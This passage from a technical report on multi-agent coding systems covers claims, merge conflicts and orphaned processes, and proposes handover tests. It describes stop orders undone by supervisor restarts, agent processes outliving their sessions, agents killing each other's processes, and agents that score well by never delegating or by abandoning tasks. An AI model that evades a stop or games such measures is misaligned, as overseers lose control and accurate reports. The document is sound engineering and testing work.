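Overall, working in parallel was 13% slower. The wait for a claim can't explain this, because it lasts 50 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of a typical run. The three tasks that slowed down were the ones for which the parallel agents wrote far more code. Pugachev attributes the extra code to optimisations and safety checks, but did not establish why the agents added them. Some of the extra code may be repeated helper code, since a check of 60 runs found conflicts that included duplicate declarations. Pugachev estimates that 5–10% of runs had such conflicts, but the same passage gives 20% for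 simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, so the estimate is unreliable.

The experiment has no version in which parallel agents work without claims, so it measures the benefit of working in parallel but can't isolate the benefit of claims. The claims may also have been less reliable than Pugachev suggests. Half of all updates took at least 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents, and 5% took more than 200 milliseconds, so two agents could each read their own name and start on the same placeholder. A longer wait would make this less likely and would still add almost no time.

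Cursor's attempts to rebuild SQLite also link poor coordination to excess code. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a summary of Lin's comparison of the company's old and new systems, gives these counts for one model:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 68,000 | 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code in the final engine | 64,305 | 9,908 |

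Cursor's old system produced three packages for the same SQL functions. Among other changes, Cursor had its planners share written design decisions, so that two planners would be less likely to build the same thing.

The old system had about one conflict per commit, and the new one may have had nearly as many per commit. The total number of conflicts fell mainly because the agents made far fewer commits. This suggests that the greatest benefit came from preventing unnecessary work, which also prevented the conflicts that work would have caused. But the new system required Cursor to build its own version control system, because Git's locks couldn't keep up with hundreds of agents.

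### Avoiding conflict by not sharing files

In the experiment where Anthropic's agents built a fantasy game, each group had 10 to 80 agents and 12 hours. The agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone has to merge into the main version. Anthropic tracked how many pull requests the agents merged and how much code they shared. An agent's code sharing on a file is the proportion of that file that other agents wrote. Its overall score is the average across its files, with more weight on files where it wrote a larger proportion.

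Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another. Its code sharing is 0.1 in the first file and 0.9 in the second, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The score is low because the agent worked mostly in its own file.

| Model | Pull requests with 80 agents | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Opened 876, merged few | Agents worked on the same files |
| Opus 4.6 | Opened 980, merged few | Agents worked on the same files |
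| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Merged most | The typical agent kept almost entirely to its own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Merged most | Relatively high |

The merged share fell as the groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This is what one would expect if agents don't coordinate, because the number of pairs that could collide grows much faster than the group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while 80 agents form 3,160, about 70 times as many. A team that can tolerate overlap with ten agents may therefore need to prevent it with 80.

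Keeping to separate files, as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did, is mostly right for a delegated task, because the delegator should keep out of the worker's files anyway. It's less useful when two tasks need the same file, such as the shop's schema. An agent that avoids this file may leave out a change the web page needs, or store the same information somewhere else. Sonnet 5's results suggest a capable model can share files without losing most of its work.

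The merge rates don't show which approach produced the best game. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people to play.

### Which tasks justify prevention

Tolerating overlap works best in searches, because a repeated finding wastes effort but damages nothing. Anthropic compared two ways of looking for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In one, 45 agents chose where to look and shared their findings on a forum. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code, which prevented overlap. With Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

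About half of the free group's findings came from parts of the code that the independent agents were not assigned to search. The two groups found a similar number of flaws per token in the parts that both searched. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and the two searches together found 275 different flaws. Assigning places to search therefore brought no clear saving, and it would have missed many flaws if nobody had thought to assign the right places.

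Agents editing code can tolerate some overlap if a tool detects conflicts and tests catch most of the remaining errors, as in the compiler project. Preventing overlap is more valuable when a task takes a long time or when there are few tasks for the number of agents. It is also worthwhile for decisions that other work will depend on, such as a theorem's statement or the name of a database column. If two agents make such a decision differently, everything built on one version may need rewriting. The formula for duplicated effort leaves out that rewriting, so it undervalues claiming decisions that can take only seconds to make.

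Irreversible actions are the clearest case for prevention. Suppose the shop wants to email its new delivery dates to 40,000 customers, and both the delegator and the worker might do it. Sending a second email takes almost no effort, but if its dates differ from the first and 1% of customers contact the shop to ask which are right, at a cost of $5 each, the duplicate costs $2,000. A claim that costs one cent then pays for itself if the chance of such a duplicate is more than 1 in 200,000. The mail gateway should enforce the claim, because agents sometimes ignore advisory ones.

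## Does a change of owner stop work that is already running?

A mail gateway that enforces a claim can refuse a second email, but it can't stop a program that is already running. When the harness records the worker as the new owner of the shop's migration, the delegator's test watcher keeps running because the operating system has no access to that record. Even if fencing tokens block its writes, the watcher can still slow down the computer or occupy a network port. A handover therefore needs a separate step that ends these programs or transfers them to the new owner. Users of several coding agents have reported failures of this step.

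### How a process outlives its parent

On Unix systems, including Linux and macOS, a process that starts another is its parent, and the new process is its child. A single command from an agent often creates several generations. Suppose the delegator's harness starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands), the shell starts the test watcher, and the watcher starts a small server for the tests to use:

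| Process | Number | Parent | Process group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| Shell | 510 | 400 | 510 |
| Test watcher | 511 | 510 | 510 |
| Test server | 520 | 511 | 520 |

If the harness ends only the shell, the watcher and the test server keep running. The Linux man-pages' *_exit(3)* explains that a dead process's children pass to init, the system's first process (process 1), or to the nearest "subreaper", a process that has registered to adopt orphans. If init adopts the watcher, nothing in the process tree connects the watcher to the delegator. A harness registered as a subreaper would adopt the watcher and could still find it.

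Closing the terminal doesn't reliably stop running work. According to the Linux man-pages' *_Exit(3p)*, when a terminal's controlling process ends, the system sends a hang-up signal only to the foreground process group. Agents run many of their commands in the background.

A signal is a notice the operating system delivers to a process. SIGTERM is a request to end. A program can respond by finishing a write and deleting its temporary files, or it can ignore the request. SIGKILL ends a process immediately, and no program can block it. The manual from GNU, a free software project, recommends SIGKILL only as a last resort. A migration script that receives SIGKILL halfway through cannot undo its changes.

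The harness can also signal a whole process group. A child starts in its parent's group but can move to a new one. The test server has done so here, so a signal to group 510 reaches the shell and the watcher but not the test server. The harness may not detect this, because the call succeeds if at least one process in the group received the signal, according to the Linux man-pages' *kill(2)*. Even a process that receives the signal may ignore it.

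An orphan is different from a zombie, which on Unix is a process that has ended but whose parent hasn't collected its exit status. Killing a zombie has no effect. It goes away only when its parent collects the status or ends. Zombies use almost no memory, but each takes up a place in the system's process list. In *Bug Report*, a user of ChatGPT's Mac app described how zombie Codex processes could stop the computer from starting new programs.

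### What each cleanup method misses

processx, a library for starting programs from the R language, offers several cleanup methods and documents their limits. The simplest is code that runs when a function finishes or fails, and kills whatever the function started. A harness can do the same at the end of a session, but if the harness itself crashes, this code never runs.

processx can also put a random label in a program's environment variables, which are settings that a process passes to its children. Every descendant normally inherits the label, so a search can find the test server even after it has changed groups and lost its parent. On macOS, security restrictions may prevent the search from reading the labels.

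Linux can send a child a signal when its parent dies, even if the parent crashes. The Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)* lists several gaps. The child's own children don't inherit the setting, so in the example the signal would end the shell but not the watcher. If the parent dies before the child has requested the signal, it may never arrive. The signal can also come too early, because Linux sends it when the thread (one of the strands of work within a program) that created the child ends, even if the harness is still running.

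A separate supervisor can clean up after a crash on Windows and macOS too. The one in processx checks every 200 milliseconds whether the parent is alive. If the parent has died, the supervisor sends SIGTERM to each child on its list, waits up to 5 seconds, and sends SIGKILL to any that remain. It doesn't stop processes that aren't on the list, and antivirus software on Windows may block it.

Most of these methods have a more basic problem in a handover, because they rely on the parent process exiting and it keeps running. The shop's delegator goes on to build the web page in the same session, so the cleanup code doesn't run, Linux sends no parent-death signal, and the supervisor finds the parent still running. The harness has to link processes to tasks instead of sessions, and clean up a task's processes when the task changes owner.

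On Linux, the harness can do this with a control group, a named set of processes. Any child process they start joins automatically and stays in the control group even if it starts a new process group. The harness could create a control group for each task. Writing "1" to the control group's cgroup.kill file kills every process in it and its subgroups, including any that start during the kill (Brauner, 2021, *docs/cgroup*). Programs previously had to "keep killing till empty" (Linux kernel, *Merge branch 'for-5.14'*). Because cgroup.kill uses SIGKILL, the harness should send SIGTERM first and wait a few seconds.

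A control group still doesn't include work that an agent starts indirectly. If the delegator tells Docker, a program that runs containers, to start a database, Docker's background service starts the database outside the task's control group.

The most thorough method is to run each task in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes, and delete the container at the handover. This also removes forgotten timers. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a note to Claude Code's cloud sessions that a timer stops when its container does, and offered a loop that keeps running. But deleting a container also destroys any unsaved files and any server the worker needs, and it doesn't stop a job on another company's computers. If the delegator and the worker share a container, deleting it stops both.

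### Test processes and tool servers left running

The evidence from products consists mostly of individual users' reports, so it establishes that these failures happen but not how often.

In May 2026, a Cursor user found four test processes that an agent had started and that kept running after Cursor was closed. Each had fully occupied a processor core for 19 to more than 25 hours. In the thread *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, Cursor replied that this was a known bug in how its sandbox works with Linux running inside Windows. The sandbox can hang as it starts, and when the agent retries, the old processes stay. The reply suggested using an older terminal tool without the sandbox, but gave no date for a fix. An earlier report, *Possible memory leak with test command?*, is closer to the shop's case because the leftover processes came from a test watcher. The user solved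 the problem by adding a test command that doesn't watch for changes.

Antigravity, Google's coding tool, starts a set of tool servers for each conversation, which are local programs that give an agent access to something such as a database. After about 11 days, one user counted 1,706 leftover processes for a single kind of server, and recovered about 28 GB of swap space (disk space used as extra memory) by killing all the leftovers. The user's report, *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, probably overstates the number of servers, since each one ran as a chain of three processes that all matched the search. Its memory figures are also inconsistent, since 1,706 processes at the stated 65 MB each would need about 111 GB, not the stated 14 GB. The user proposes killing each server's process group when a conversation ends, but the thread doesn't mention a fix.

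Another Antigravity report, *Orphan after window close*, describes processes that outlived their window and ignored SIGTERM. A connection that should have signalled their parent's exit was still open. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user saw the same fault with Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A fault that appears with three models from two companies is almost certainly in the harness, so training a model to give up tasks wouldn't fix it.

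*The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) traces a similar fault in OpenAI's Codex to its code. Each subagent started its own copy of every local tool server. When the subagent finished, Codex ended its shell commands but not these servers, so the number left over was

subagents × tool servers × processes per server

With five tool servers of two processes each, 40 subagents would leave 400 processes. One user had 1,537 orphaned processes and 1,319 zombies, which together used about 37 GB of memory and another 40 GB of swap space. Version 0.120.0 of Codex added cleanup for when the app disconnects, but subagents still left servers behind. One of the reports included a proposed 11-line fix, but the issues were still open on 18 April 2026. Another person, who ran tool servers in Docker, found that the servers ended only after the user quit Codex (*STDIO MCP Servers (Docker cmd) per sub-agent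 never release*), because Codex had tied them to the session instead of the subagent's task.

In *How does one quit the Codex application on Windows?*, one user reduced the problem by adding cleanup instructions to a project, and another replied that the app should do the cleanup itself. Instructions can help with a test server that the agent started, but they are less suited to tool servers, because the harness starts those and they may not appear in the model's context.

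Claude Code has also left subagent processes running. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* (2026), a user reported that each subagent left an instance running until the computer ran out of memory. This happened in Cursor's terminal but not in an ordinary one. In *cc-reaper*, a cleanup tool for Claude Code, theQuert lists leftover subagents that each use 180 to 300 MB of memory.

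### A stop order that a restart undid

Claude Code now runs background sessions under its own supervisor. According to Anthropic's *agent view*, the supervisor restarts a session if its process ends unexpectedly. This is useful when a worker crashes, but a killed process can look just like a crashed one. The exception is a session that the user moved to the background by hand, which the supervisor marks as stopped if its process is killed. If the session started in the background, killing its process probably just causes the supervisor to restart it.

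The proper way to end a session is the command "claude stop", but before version 2.1.199 a restart could silently undo it. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.199* (2026) dates that version to 2 July 2026. In the release notes, Anthropic describes a stop that "raced a background-agent respawn", meaning that the two happened at almost the same time. The note doesn't give the sequence, but it could have been like this:

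| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The worker's process crashes, and the supervisor prepares to restart it |
| 50 ms | The user orders a stop. The old process is already dead, so there is nothing to end |
| 100 ms | The supervisor starts a new process, and the worker resumes the migration |

A signal acts once, on whatever process exists at that moment. To keep the worker stopped, the harness has to save the state the user wants, and the supervisor has to compare it with the actual state:

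| Wanted state | Actual state | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Dead | Starts the process |
| Stopped | Alive | Ends the process |
| Running | Alive | Nothing |
| Stopped | Dead | Nothing |

In the example, the order at 50 milliseconds changes the wanted state to "stopped". The supervisor reads this at 100 milliseconds and doesn't start a new process. The order could still arrive after the supervisor reads the state but before it starts the process. If the supervisor repeats the comparison every second, it corrects this within about a second. The harness can prevent it with a lock that keeps the wanted state from changing between the check and the start. A saved state also survives a crash of the supervisor, unlike a signal.

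Anthropic has fixed several related faults. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.191* lists a fix for background agents that came back after a user had stopped them. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* lists one for a session that repeated a cancelled turn when it restarted after a stall. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* includes a similar fix for a stopped reply that ran again after a restart. A harness therefore has to save the cancellation of a single turn as well as the end of a whole session.

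Only an explicit command should change the wanted state. A message from the delegator to a stopped worker should not change it, although it does in Claude Code.

For a handover, the harness can save each process's wanted state with the fencing token the process started under. When the migration passes to the worker with token 34, the wanted state of every process started under token 33 becomes "stopped", unless the delegator has arranged to keep the process or pass it on. A supervisor that finds the old test watcher dead then does not restart it.

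An agent's agreement to stop doesn't necessarily stop the commands it has started, either. Since November 2026, Claude Code's harness has delivered messages to running background agents sooner by moving the agent's current command to the background. Anthropic notes that the command keeps running. A worker could therefore agree to return the migration to the delegator while its script is still changing the database. Similarly, when a workflow engine cancels a step, the harness still has to end the step's processes.

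### Passing on a server the worker needs

Ending everything would be simpler, but the worker may need some of what is running. Claude Code has to make similar choices when a user moves an open session to the background. The conversation stays the same, but it continues in a different process:

- Background commands, scheduled loops and most background subagents carry over.
- Monitors, which watch for events, stop. The harness warns the user first.
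- A workflow continues only if Claude relaunches it, and any subagents that were still running start again from the beginning.

A foreground command is riskier. Claude Code normally waits about ten seconds for it to finish and then stops it. Anthropic warns that Claude has no record in the new session that the command started, so it may run a command such as a migration script again.

In a delegation, the harness can avoid this with a list of everything the task has left running. For the shop's migration, the list might look like this:

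| Running | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database server on port 5432 | Pass to the worker | The worker needs it to try out the script |
| Test watcher | Stop | It resets the test database |
| Code formatter | Let it finish before the handover | It is halfway through the schema file |
| Reminder to resume the migration | Cancel | The delegator no longer has the task |

The harness should draw up this list from the task's control group and its own record of timers, because a delegator would leave out a watcher it had forgotten. The delegator then adds what each program is for, which the harness usually can't work out. For anything the delegator passes on, the list should also include how to stop it and whether other agents use it. The worker confirms each entry it accepts, and the harness stops any program that nobody accepts.

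If the database server is missing from the list, the worker may try to start its own and find the port already in use. *MCP Process Leak / Orphaned Children on Restart* describes this risk in Cursor, where leftover tool servers can block the MongoDB database's port.

Listing the worker as the new owner doesn't change the database server's position in the process tree, and Unix has no ordinary command for moving a running process to a chosen parent. If the delegator's session ends and its cleanup code kills all its descendants, the worker loses its database in the middle of the migration. The harness should start such servers under a supervisor that outlives both agents. Otherwise, it has to move the server to the worker's control group and remove it from the delegator's cleanup list.

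Timers can keep a whole session alive. Claude Code counts a pending scheduled task as work, so the supervisor doesn't shut down the delegator's session while a reminder is waiting. A change in November 2026 reduces this risk for loops in which the agent sets its own next wake-up. These loops now end if the agent finishes a turn without scheduling another wake-up. Before the change, the harness scheduled one anyway.

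### Killing another agent's process by mistake

Cursor's reply about the leftover tests suggested a command that kills every process with "bun test" in its command line, and the Antigravity report has similar commands for tool servers. These commands free the memory at once, but they can kill processes that another agent is using as well as orphans. If the shop's delegator ended its watcher by killing everything that matched "npm test", it would also kill the worker's test run. The worker might then look for a bug in a script that was correct.

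In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a Codex user killed tool servers that seemed orphaned and got an error from a Codex session that was still running. The user nevertheless suggested telling agents to remove orphaned servers after each run. If several agents are running, they could kill each other's servers.

The cleanup tool from theQuert is more careful. It kills a process group only if the group's leader is a Claude Code session, because Chrome and Cursor can have Claude processes in their own groups and would be killed too if the tool checked every member. It also spares certain servers that several sessions share, even if their original parent process has exited. But an optional part of the tool ends any session whose processes use more than 4 GB of memory, even if that session is still working.

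A process number doesn't reliably identify a process on its own either, because the operating system reuses numbers. Version 2.1.200 of Claude Code fixed a bug where background agents never restarted after a crash because a leftover lock file contained a dead process's number, which the system had since given to another program. Reused agent names can cause the same confusion. Before version 2.1.199, a message could go to the wrong agent if a new agent had taken an old one's name.

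A harness can identify a process more reliably by its process ID and start time, or by its task's control group, than by the ID alone. The harness should let an agent end only processes that belong to a task the agent owns. If the worker finds an unfamiliar watcher resetting its database, the worker should ask the harness who owns the watcher before anyone kills it.

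## How to test whether a handover was clean

A harness that records which task each process belongs to can also check a handover after it has happened, if its log covers events, files and processes. A tester can use the log to check the four conditions for a clean handover by working out whether two agents acted as owner at once, how long the task had no owner, whether the former owner changed anything after the handover, and whether the delegator took the task back without an explicit step.

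### What the log has to contain

Sarkar's tool grite writes one row per event, with the agent, the time, the task, the kind of event and the outcome of any request for a lease. A handover test also needs the fencing token that each write carried and the start and end of every process. For the online shop's migration, part of the log might look like this:

| Minute | Agent | Token | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
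| 0 | Worker | 34 | Takes over the migration from the delegator |
| 6 | Delegator | 33 | Saves the schema file |
| 20 | Worker | 34 | Completes the migration |
| 21 | Delegator | – | Completes the web page |
| 22 | Delegator | 33 | Starts a second migration script |
| 31 | Delegator | 33 | Saves the script and completes the migration again |
| 35 | Delegator | 33 | Its test watcher ends |

The harness shouldn't be the only source of these rows, because its record can be wrong. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) interrupted agents' actions on a small database and kept a separate record at the database. When Xu switched off the system's logging of each action before and after it happens, the database had changed in all 170 relevant trials, but the system had no record that the action had finished. In a handover test, the file service and the database should therefore write their own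 rows.

Some writes bypass the file service. Comparing snapshots of the covered files with the log reveals any change that has no matching row. A snapshot doesn't show which agent made a change, so each agent should run under its own user account.

Logging can also interfere with the work. Xu's full system would not mark an action as finished without saved evidence. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. A test log should not be able to block a task this way, because the test would then cause some of the abandoned tasks it counts.

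### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | Condition it checks | In the log above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-work rate | Completions of a task that another agent had already completed, divided by all completions | Never two owners | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Late writes per handover | Writes that reach a resource after a higher token has, divided by handovers | No effect from a former owner | 2 |
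| Orphaned running time | Minutes that a former owner's processes run after the handover, unless the new owner accepted them | No effect from a former owner | 35 |
| Tasks left without an owner | Tasks with no live owner for longer than a set limit, such as two minutes | Never without an owner for long | 0 |
| Reclaims without notice | Times a former owner resumes a task without an explicit reclaim, or before the worker has stopped or lost its lease | Reclaim only by an explicit step | 1 |

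Sarkar points out that the duplicate-work rate misses partial overlap. If the delegator had given up on its second script after eight minutes, the rate would have been zero. The share of duplicated steps, which the proposed training reward uses, would have included the steps from those eight minutes.

The test should count attempted late writes to measure how the agent behaves, and successful ones to measure how well the system protects the files. It should identify late writes by their token rather than by timestamps, because the agents' clocks may differ.

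Orphaned running time is the total across all orphaned processes, so two watchers that each run for 35 minutes count as 70 minutes. If a process is still running when the trial ends, the tester knows only the minimum orphaned time, so every trial should continue for the same period after the work is finished. A name in the task list isn't enough to show that a task has an owner, because the recorded owner may have crashed.

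### Model checking a lock protocol

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport designed TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically. Its model checker, TLC, checks every state a small model of the system can reach. For a lock protocol, a state consists of the current owner, the highest token the lock service has issued, the highest token the file service has received, and any writes still in transit. The state changes when a lease expires, an agent sends a write, or the network delivers one.

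The designer then states an invariant, a rule that must be true in every state. For a handover it could be:

once an owner with token t has started work, the file service accepts no write with a token below t

If the file service doesn't compare tokens, the checker soon finds a sequence that ends in a late write. Even with the comparison added, the checker finds one if the worker can read the schema file before presenting its token. A designer could easily overlook such a sequence, and ordinary tests might never produce it.

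This method carries over well to language models because the model of the agent can be very crude. The designer lets the agent send any write at any time, with any token it has ever held. That covers everything a confused agent could do through the file service, so the result is valid for every language model. But the agent is also free to do nothing, or to spend an hour on a second script, so the checker can't establish that the migration gets finished or that nobody duplicates it. It also checks the design, not the code, and it can't find a route that the designer left out, such as a command line that writes directly to the disk.

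### Randomized property tests

A property test runs the real code on random inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. Sarkar used this method on grite's shared record. The tests generated hundreds of sets of events, delivered them to two copies of the record in random orders, and checked that the copies ended up byte-for-byte identical.

Simple scripts can stand in for the agents when testing handovers. They acquire leases, pause, write, crash and transfer tasks in random order, while the test checks the invariant above on the real lock service and file service. Thousands of these sequences take little compute because no language model is involved. If a sequence fails, the tester can replay it from its random seed and remove steps until only those that cause the failure remain.

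Replaying works much less well with a language model, because the model may act differently the next time and a single run can take many minutes. Xu got around this by recording 96 responses from two models and reusing them in 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on Linux, without calling a model again. This tests how the harness handles an agent's requests, but it can't show how the agent would react to a rejected write, because the responses are fixed.

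### Fault injection in the manner of Jepsen

Jepsen tests distributed databases by causing faults while they run. To test etcd, a store for locks and configuration, Jepsen ran clusters of five machines, cut network connections, paused and crashed machines, and moved clocks by up to hundreds of seconds. In one test, five programs used an etcd lock to protect a set of numbers stored outside etcd. Each program read the set, waited about a second and wrote it back with a unique number added. Jepsen then looked for numbers that were missing even though the write had succeeded.

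With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18% of the updates were lost. Leases of one to three seconds generally failed within minutes even without faults. One cause was a bug in etcd that could grant a waiting program the lock after that program's lease had expired. Updates to data inside etcd were safe when each included a check on the lock. In its reply, the etcd project accepted that a paused holder without a fencing token might act at the same time as the new holder.

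The unique numbers would be useful with agents too. If the file service adds a numbered comment to the schema file at each save, a missing number reveals a lost update even when all the shop's tests pass.

Jepsen warns that its method can "prove the presence of bugs, but not their absence". The fault may also be outside the lock service. Years later, Jepsen's *jetcd 0.8.2* traced some of the unexplained problems to etcd's Java library, which repeated requests that might already have succeeded. A handover test should therefore cover the harness and its retries as well as the lock service.

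Fault injection suits agents whose behaviour varies, since the tester only has to count outcomes over many runs. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. In runs without an injected fault, messages passed unchanged through the same interception software, so the fault was the only planned difference.

Zhou and colleagues also checked that each fault had taken effect. Of 16,200 planned faults in the main experiment, they excluded 318 that never happened, for instance because the run ended first. Xu did not check this at first. The original records did not show whether responses had been lost or delayed in 500 trials on each platform, so Xu had to run a second experiment that recorded this.

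A test also can't rely on error messages. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7% of failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, and the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. A handover message that has lost its list of files would be this kind of fault.

Ready-made tools cover only part of this testing. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that disturbs messages, model calls and tool calls, but leaves coordination faults to future work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists faults with the behaviour a tester should expect, such as the orchestrator reassigning a task when an agent crashes. Checking for reassignment is not enough to test a handover, because the first agent may restart and carry on with the task. The test has to continue until the first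 agent has had a chance to do so.

### A proposed test suite

The suite below is an untested proposal. Each trial runs on its own virtual machine, which the delegator and the worker share so that leftover processes can interfere. Putting many trials on one machine would cause failures that have nothing to do with handovers. Martin reports that when Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processor time ran out.

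| Test | What the tester does | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled delegator | Pauses the delegator's harness for two minutes while the delegator itself is working on the migration, so that its 60-second lease expires and a worker takes over | The file service rejects the delegator's save. The delegator looks up the owner, stops working on the migration and ends its watcher |
| Killed worker | Kills the worker's harness when half the dates are filled in, and restarts it five minutes later | Within two minutes the delegator reclaims the task and gives it to one new worker, which first finds out what is already done. The restarted worker writes nothing |
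| Late message | Holds back the worker's final report for ten minutes | The delegator looks up the task instead of writing a second script, and checks the finished migration. The late report doesn't restart any work |
| Cancellation against restart | Kills the worker's process and orders it to stop at a random moment in the next 200 milliseconds | After two seconds no process of the worker is running, and none starts later |
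| Tempting fix | Plants a misspelt column name in the worker's unfinished script, which breaks the web page's tests | The delegator tells the worker, or reclaims the task before correcting the name |

The test with the stalled delegator also has to pause the software that renews the lease. Otherwise the lease never expires, and every agent passes.

When the tester kills the worker, the test should count duplicates and also check that the new worker can determine how many dates its predecessor filled in. Xu tested a version of the system that could block repeated actions but didn't check the database after a crash. It produced no duplicates in 100 crashes, but in all 100 it couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

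The result also depends on which action the test uses. One of Xu's actions could succeed only if a record was in a particular earlier state, so a second attempt failed even in systems with no protection against duplicates. Adding a column also fails the second time, so a test that used only this step would make a careless agent look safe. Moving every delivery date back by one day would reveal the repetition, because the dates would end up two days back.

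Testing the race between a cancellation and a restart takes many trials. If the fault appears only when the cancellation arrives within a particular 5 of the 200 milliseconds, each trial has a 2.5% chance of triggering it, and it takes 119 trials to have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

When a test tempts the delegator to fix a mistake in the script it handed over, the delegator must be technically able to edit that script. Otherwise the test measures only its permissions. Some trials should also put the same mistake in the delegator's own web page, because otherwise an agent that corrects nothing would get a perfect score.

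The tester can run the whole suite once with the token checks blocking old writes and once with the checks only recording them. The second run shows how much damage the agents would do if nothing blocked those writes.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent trials and finds no late write. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce it at least one time in 20 is the solution of

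(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be about 1%. A company with 1,000 handovers a day could therefore have ten late writes a day with an agent that passed every trial. As a rule of thumb, n clean trials rule out rates above about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. If one of the 300 trials does contain a late write, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

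A few clean handovers are weak evidence that handovers are reliably clean. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which injects faults into agents' tools, used two trials per configuration. In a handover test of that size, two clean results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%.

The calculation also requires independent trials, which are hard to get. Xu warns that the 7,513 trials on each platform came from only 24 cases. If a tester repeats each version of a scenario m times, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same version, the n trials are worth about

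n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With 30 versions of the migration, ten repeats of each and ρ = 0.2, the 300 trials are worth 107, and the limit rises from 1% to about 2.8%. If repeats always gave the same result, the trials would be worth only 30 and the limit would be 9.5%. A test with no late writes provides no way to estimate ρ, so it is safer to write more versions than to repeat the same ones.

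Zhou and colleagues deal with repeats by drawing whole tasks at random from their data, thousands of times, and measuring how much the result varies. This doesn't help when there are no failures, because every draw then contains zero late writes and the calculated uncertainty is also zero. Xu cautions against reading that zero as perfect precision.

### Coordination failure or lack of skill

A broken migration doesn't prove that the handover went wrong, because the agent may be bad at writing migrations. Yang and colleagues argue that current evaluations can't separate these causes, and recommend varying how much agents compete for the same resources. For the shop, the same two tasks could run at four levels:

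| Level | Arrangement | What a further drop in success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent does both tasks | Failures here are a lack of skill |
| 2 | A worker writes the migration in a separate copy, and the delegator waits for it | Information lost in the brief or the report |
| 3 | Both work at once on a shared schema file | Conflicting edits |
| 4 | They also share the test database and the watcher | Interference from processes |

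Suppose the success rates at the four levels are 90%, 85%, 70% and 50%. Of the 50 points of failure at the last level, 10 are due to skill, 5 to lost information, 15 to conflicting edits and 20 to processes. With 100 runs per level, the 5-point difference between the first two levels could easily be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) proposes measuring this noise by comparing runs of equivalent configurations, where any difference must be due to chance.

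Task difficulty affects the result. CooperBench (Khatua et al.) found the largest gap between one agent and two on tasks of medium difficulty. If a migration is so easy that every run succeeds, or so hard that every run fails, the four levels will look alike.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, offer a more exact method for finished code. They run the same tests on agent A's change alone, on B's alone and on both together, and count

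Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

where each F is the set of tests that fail. Δ is therefore the number of tests that fail only when the changes meet. In the shop, a test that already fails with the migration alone would not count against the handover.

Xia and colleagues' first results were misleading. They had run each change alone only on its own tests, so if B's change by itself broke one of A's tests, the failure first appeared when the two changes were combined and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. With both errors corrected, only one of 834 runs on pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework, showed any interference.

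That doesn't mean agents coordinate well, because the pairs came from changes that people had already reviewed and merged, probably removing any incompatibility. When Xia and colleagues built tasks in which one change altered a function that the other relied on, 97% of runs failed. Tests of handovers also have to create the conflict on purpose, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work.

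In the same constructed tasks, a short message describing the other change rescued 82% of runs. A similar message can show whether the delegator missed the fact that the worker owns the migration or disregarded it. The tester repeats the suite with that fact stated in every prompt to the delegator. If the late writes stop, the delegator had lacked the information or overlooked it. If they continue, a better record of owners won't be enough.

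Any such remedy needs to be compared with a plain retry, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt anyway. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that made agents ordering food for a group read their messages before they could place the order. More of the failed orders succeeded when they were rerun with the rule than when they were rerun without it.

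### Agents that score well by avoiding handovers

An agent that never delegates has no late writes, and neither does one that delegates and then abandons the task. The measures therefore need a denominator that includes the handovers that should have happened. Here are invented results for three agents on 100 tasks that call for delegation:

| Agent | Delegated | Late writes per handover | Finished | Delegated, clean and finished |
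|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates normally | 95 | 0.06 | 90 | 85 |
| Keeps the work | 2 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Abandons tasks | 95 | 0 | 40 | 38 |

Judged by late writes alone, the first agent is the worst. The last column shows that it is by far the best.

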